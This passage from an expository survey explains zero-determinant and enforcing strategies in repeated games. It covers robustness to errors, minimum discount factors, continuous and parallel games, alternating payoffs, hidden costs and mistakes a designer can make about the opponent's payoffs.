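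Some recent papers replace the exact linear relation between payoffs with a looser constraint. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* describes exact linear relations as "knife-edge conditions" and gives an example in which a player enforces a nonlinear condition that confines the payoffs to a region. In *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, players incur an internal penalty when they act against their own values. This makes exact linear control impossible, but under some conditions a player can still keep a combination of the two payoffs above or below a limit.

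A looser constraint may not be enough for steering. For example, a player might guarantee that it never gets less than its opponent without giving the opponent any reason to cooperate. An approximately linear relation between their payoffs is more useful because it still links most of the opponent's gains to the enforcer's.

Players can also misunderstand the game itself. *Misperception influence on zero-determinant strategies in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2022) studies a case in which the two players see the game differently and only the enforcer knows it.

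### Errors in groups

Nobody seems to have published comparable limits for groups of more than two players. Mamiya and colleagues left them to future work in 2021, and later research on groups has mostly addressed other questions. For example, *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (2025) derives conditions for equalizers in a public goods game without errors.

*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* cites errors as one reason why it is hard to reconcile individual and collective interests in large groups. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* observes that generous players cope with errors better than proportional tit-for-tat players because they are more likely to accept an accidental defection.

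Suppose an enforcer using proportional tit-for-tat in the public goods game makes the wrong move with probability ε, and the others contribute in a share f of rounds on average. The enforcer then contributes in a share (1 − 2ε)f + ε of rounds, so its payoff differs from the others' average by at most εc, where c is the size of a contribution. If c is 1 and the error rate is 1%, the difference is at most 0.01 points. The same limit applies if the enforcer acts correctly but misreads each of the others' moves with probability ε. The fair relation is therefore about as robust as it is between two players.

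Cooperation is again more fragile. If all five players in the earlier example use proportional tit-for-tat and sometimes make errors, they end up contributing in half of the rounds, and their average payoff falls from 2 to 1. If they all use a generous strategy with a slope of 0.8 and φ = 1, they average 1.95 with 1% errors. Players in larger groups have to be less forgiving, because a generous strategy deters a lone defector there only if it is nearly fair. In a group of 20 with a slope of 0.95, the average payoff at the same error rate is 1.83.

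## Short games, many actions and the limits of existence

Even an enforcer that never makes a mistake or misreads a move needs time, because it corrects each imbalance in later rounds. When the game ends, the last imbalance stays uncorrected. The effect of that imbalance depends on the length of the game, and the enforcer can make corrections only if the payoffs allow it.

### The cost of an ending

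Suppose a tit-for-tat player meets an opponent that always defects. The opponent scores 5 points more in the first round, and both get 1 point in each later round. The first round has a weight of 1 − δ in the long-run payoffs, so the opponent leads by 5(1 − δ) points per round, which is 0.5 when δ = 0.9 and 0.05 when δ = 0.99.

Opening with defection doesn't help, because the tit-for-tat player then leads an unconditional cooperator by the same amount. Tossing a coin for the first move halves the largest error but doesn't remove it.

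*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* proves that no strategy, however long its memory, can enforce exactly equal payoffs in the discounted prisoner's dilemma. The enforcer can tie with a permanent defector only by never cooperating and with an unconditional cooperator only by never defecting, but it has to make its first move before it can tell which one it faces.

Other relations can hold exactly on average, even though each particular game still ends with an uncorrected imbalance. The enforcer compensates by choosing its opening move to fit the relation and adjusting its later corrections for the chance that the game stops. The correction rule becomes

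probability of cooperating next = [(1 or 0) + φ × imbalance − (1 − δ) × p₀] / δ

where p₀ is the probability that the enforcer opens with cooperation. An enforcer that ignores discounting and keeps to the original rule misses its line by at most (1 − δ)/φ.

### The shortest game for a given slope

For each enforceable relation, *Expectation-enforcing strategies* gives the lowest discount factor at which a player can enforce it. The generous relation with s = ½ and l = 3 illustrates how this minimum arises.

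If the opponent always cooperates, the payoffs lie on this line only if the enforcer always cooperates too, so the enforcer must cooperate in the first round. If the opponent always defects, the payoffs lie on the line only if the enforcer cooperates in 2/9 of the rounds, weighted by discounting. The first round has a weight of 1 − δ. If that exceeds 2/9, the enforcer has already cooperated too much after one round, and even defecting in every later round can't bring the payoffs back to the line.

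The discount factor must therefore be at least 7/9, which means the game must last at least 4.5 rounds on average. At exactly 7/9, an enforcer that opens with cooperation and then uses (1, 0, 6/7, 0) keeps the payoffs on the line against every opponent.

With the usual payoffs, the paper's formula for slopes from 0 to 1 simplifies to

lowest discount factor = (2 + 3s) / (4 + s)

The baseline makes no difference, so generous and extortionate strategies with the same slope need games of the same length.

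| Slope | Lowest discount factor | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equalizer) | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| 1/2 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 24.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 250 |
| 1 (fair) | 1 | No finite number |

In a game that lasts ten rounds on average, the steepest exact slope is 0.76, so most of the useful range is available even in fairly short games.

The enforcer, however, controls only average payoffs. At δ = 7/9, 22% of games end after the first round, and in each of those a permanent defector scores 5 points and the enforcer 0. If an enforcer plays one short game with each opponent, the payoffs in most of those games may fall far from its line.

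### Longer memory adds nothing

These minimums apply to strategies of any complexity. *Expectation-enforcing strategies* shows that if any strategy can enforce a relation, a simple one that switches between two fixed ways of acting can enforce it at the same discount factor. Each way of acting may itself involve chance. To choose the probability of each, the enforcer needs only the opponent's last move and its own probabilities from the previous round.

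This differs slightly from a memory-one strategy, in which the enforcer remembers the move it actually made. The probability with which it chose that move can summarise more of the earlier rounds than the move itself. In a donation game, where each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, the enforcer can react to the opponent's last move alone.

The theorem covers only games with the same payoff table in every round, so it does not conflict with Ueda's example of a game with alternating payoffs, in which an enforcer needed a running total to equalise the payoffs. It also concerns only what a player can enforce, so longer memory might still help with other things, such as recovering from mistakes.

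The paper also provides a mechanical test. The enforcer needs one way of acting that makes the expected imbalance never negative, whatever the opponent does, and another that makes it never positive. A designer can write the imbalances in a table, with a row for each of the enforcer's actions and a column for each of the opponent's. The designer then looks for one set of row weights that makes every column's weighted total zero or more, and another set that makes every total zero or less.

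Both searches are *linear programs*, which computers can solve efficiently even when the tables are large. Two more linear programs give the lowest discount factor and the strategy itself. Randomising can shorten the game the enforcer needs. In one of the paper's two-action examples, it lowers the minimum average length from four rounds to three.

### Which games allow control

Ueda (2025), in *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games*, restates a similar condition that he proved earlier for games without discounting. The enforcer needs one action after which the opponent never gets more than the relation prescribes, and another after which the opponent never gets less. Here each must be a single action rather than a random mixture.

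For example, an enforcer in the prisoner's dilemma can hold its opponent's payoff at 2, because the opponent gets at most 1 when the enforcer defects and at least 3 when the enforcer cooperates. The enforcer can't hold its own payoff at 2 in the same way, because either action can leave it above or below 2. It gets 1 or 5 when it defects and 0 or 3 when it cooperates.

In rock-paper-scissors, every action can win or lose. The enforcer therefore has no action that guarantees it won't fall behind, so Ueda's condition for a fair strategy fails. A player that chooses uniformly at random still breaks even on average against any opponent, and *Expectation-enforcing strategies* counts this as enforcement. But the opponent gets the same average payoff whatever it does, so the strategy is no use for steering.

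### A continuous range of actions

Players can often choose how much to cooperate. McAvoy and Hauert studied a donation game in which each player invests any amount from zero to a maximum. They found that an enforcer can control the payoffs by investing only zero or the maximum, even if the opponent uses every level in between. The more the opponent invests, the more likely the enforcer is to respond with the maximum.

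If the maximum investment costs c and gives the other player b, a relation with slope s requires a discount factor of at least

(sb + c) / (b + sc)

In one of their examples, c is 4 and b is about 4.91. A slope of ½ then requires a discount factor of 0.93, which means games last about 15 rounds on average.

Using only the extremes can be wasteful. In this example the benefits level off, so two players who invest equally do best at about 40% of the maximum. Each then gets 2.39, compared with 0.91 if both invest the maximum.

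Without discounting, if a fair enforcer uses only the extreme investments, the opponent's best response gives each player 1.49. If the enforcer copies the opponent's exact investment, the payoffs are still equal, but the best response gives each player 2.39. A designer therefore has a reason to let the enforcer use more of the available actions than the payoff relation requires.

### Several games at once

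Two agents may also play several games with each other in parallel. Ueda asks when a player can control the total payoffs from these games.

He combines the usual prisoner's dilemma with *matching pennies*, in which each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they don't. Whichever side the enforcer shows, the opponent may gain or lose a point, so no equalizer exists in matching pennies under Ueda's definition.

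One does exist in the combined game. By cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, the enforcer guarantees the opponent a total of at least 3 − 1 = 2. By defecting, it limits the opponent to 1 + 1 = 2. It can therefore hold the opponent's total at 2, but at no other value.

That narrow range comes from the definition. If the enforcer chooses its side of the coin at random, the opponent averages 0 in matching pennies. The enforcer can then use an ordinary equalizer in the prisoner's dilemma to hold the opponent's total anywhere from 1 to 3.

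The equalizer here exists only because one of the games is the prisoner's dilemma. Ueda proves that if none of the games has an equalizer separately, the combination has none either.

Fair strategies are even more restricted. When the players' positions in each game are symmetric, the enforcer can equalise the total payoffs only if a fair strategy exists in every game. The opponent might always choose the same action as the enforcer, which gives both the same payoff. No action therefore guarantees the enforcer a lead in one game, so it cannot be sure of offsetting a deficit in another.

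### Payoffs that alternate

Nakamura and Ueda, who showed that a fair strategy may not exist when two payoff tables alternate, also found the exact condition under which a fair memory-one strategy exists. The enforcer's lead in a round is its payoff minus the opponent's. The condition is that, in each table, one of the enforcer's moves gives it at least as good a lead as the other move, whatever the opponent does.

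The example with mutual-defection payoffs of 4 and −2 fails this test in even rounds because the enforcer's better move depends on its opponent's move, which it can't see in advance. Against a cooperator, the enforcer's lead is 5 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. Against a defector, its lead is −6 if it defects and −5 if it cooperates.

Tit-for-tat needs a stricter condition. Add the enforcer's payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, then subtract its payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. The result must be the same in both tables. One of Nakamura and Ueda's numerical examples fails this test:

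| Enforcer's move, opponent's move | Payoffs in the first table | Payoffs in the second table |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Cooperates, defects | 1, 4 | −1, 6 |
| Defects, cooperates | 6, −1 | 4, 1 |
| Defects, defects | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

The tables list the enforcer's payoff first, and the averages over the two tables are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. If play starts in the second table, an opponent that repeats the sequence cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate gains 2 points on a tit-for-tat player every four rounds.

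A fair strategy still exists for this game, and it differs from tit-for-tat after only two outcomes. If the enforcer has exploited the opponent in the first table, it cooperates next with probability 5/7 instead of 1. If the opponent has exploited the enforcer in the second table, the enforcer cooperates again with probability 2/5 instead of 0. In simulations with 200 random opponents, this strategy equalised the payoffs, but tit-for-tat didn't.

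Nakamura and Ueda list discounting, imperfect observation and changing states as separate restrictions on an enforcer. They describe finding a general condition for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under such restrictions as an open problem.

### Costs that the enforcer cannot see

In the games so far, the players' moves alone have determined their payoffs. In *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (July 2026), players incur an internal penalty for acting against their values, so the same two moves can give the opponent different payoffs. The enforcer doesn't see this difference, so it can't react to it.

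The paper proves that this rules out exact control over payoffs that include the internal costs, which are the payoffs the opponent cares about. An enforcer can still impose a linear relation between the visible payoffs, because those depend only on the moves.

An opponent's hidden preference for defection could undermine its incentive to cooperate. Against the generous strategy (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), an opponent gains 1.11 visible points per round by switching from constant defection to constant cooperation. If its hidden preference for defection is worth more than that to it, it does better by continuing to defect.

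The paper replaces exact control with an enforced limit. In one example with the usual payoffs, the penalty for cooperating against one's value is 0.01 and the penalty for defecting against it is 2. The paper gives a strategy that is supposed to keep the opponent's payoff below 1, whatever the opponent does.

That isn't quite right. From the paper's own equations, the opponent's payoff is

1 + 0.01 × (share of rounds in which it cooperates and values cooperation) − 2 × (share of rounds in which it defects but values cooperation)

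An opponent that always cooperates and always values cooperation therefore gets 1.01. The strategy does impose a limit, but the limit is 1.01. The paper's general theorem has the same weakness, because it requires the two internal costs to differ by at least an amount that depends on the opponent's behaviour.

Enforcing an inequality between payoffs is easier than enforcing an equation. Ueda notes that a player can do it by starting from a zero-determinant strategy and using one of the two actions more often. Without discounting, for example, a player that defects at least as often as tit-for-tat after every outcome has a competitive strategy, meaning that its long-run average payoff is at least its opponent's.

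### What a designer has to know about the game

The designer needs both players' payoffs to calculate an imbalance, and a fairly small mistake about the opponent's can remove its incentive to cooperate.

Suppose a designer chooses the generous strategy (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), believing that the opponent gets 5 for exploiting the enforcer, when the payoff is actually 5.8. The opponent can defect after every round of mutual cooperation and cooperate after every other outcome. It averages 3.06 this way, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating, and the enforcer's payoff falls to 2.57.

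A designer who knew the true payoff could use (1, 0.14, 0.8, 0.2), which makes full cooperation the best response again. Tit-for-tat would have worked despite the mistake, because an opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating against it averages only 2.9. A more generous strategy therefore leaves the designer less room for error about the opponent's payoffs.

If the designer is wrong only about the unit or zero point of the opponent's payoffs, an upward-sloping line still slopes upward and the opponent's best response stays the same. But equal payoffs mean little unless the designer can measure both players' payoffs on a common scale.

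Even when payoffs are measured on a common scale, equal payoffs may be the wrong target. In an example from *Expectation-enforcing strategies*, the enforcer can give up 1 so that the opponent gains 3, while the opponent can give up 1 so that the enforcer gains 2. If both always cooperate, the enforcer's net payoff is 1 and the opponent's is 2.

The enforcer can equalise the payoffs if the discount factor is at least ¾. But if the opponent always cooperates, the enforcer has to withhold a quarter of its contributions, which leaves each player with 1.25 and lowers the total from 3 to 2.5. A relation that gives the opponent twice the enforcer's payoff would allow full cooperation, but the enforcer can enforce it exactly only if there is no discounting.

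If the opponent took over the enforcer's role, it couldn't equalise the payoffs at all. Each of its contributions changes the difference between the payoffs by 3, while each of the other player's changes it by 4, so it could never fully offset what the other player does.
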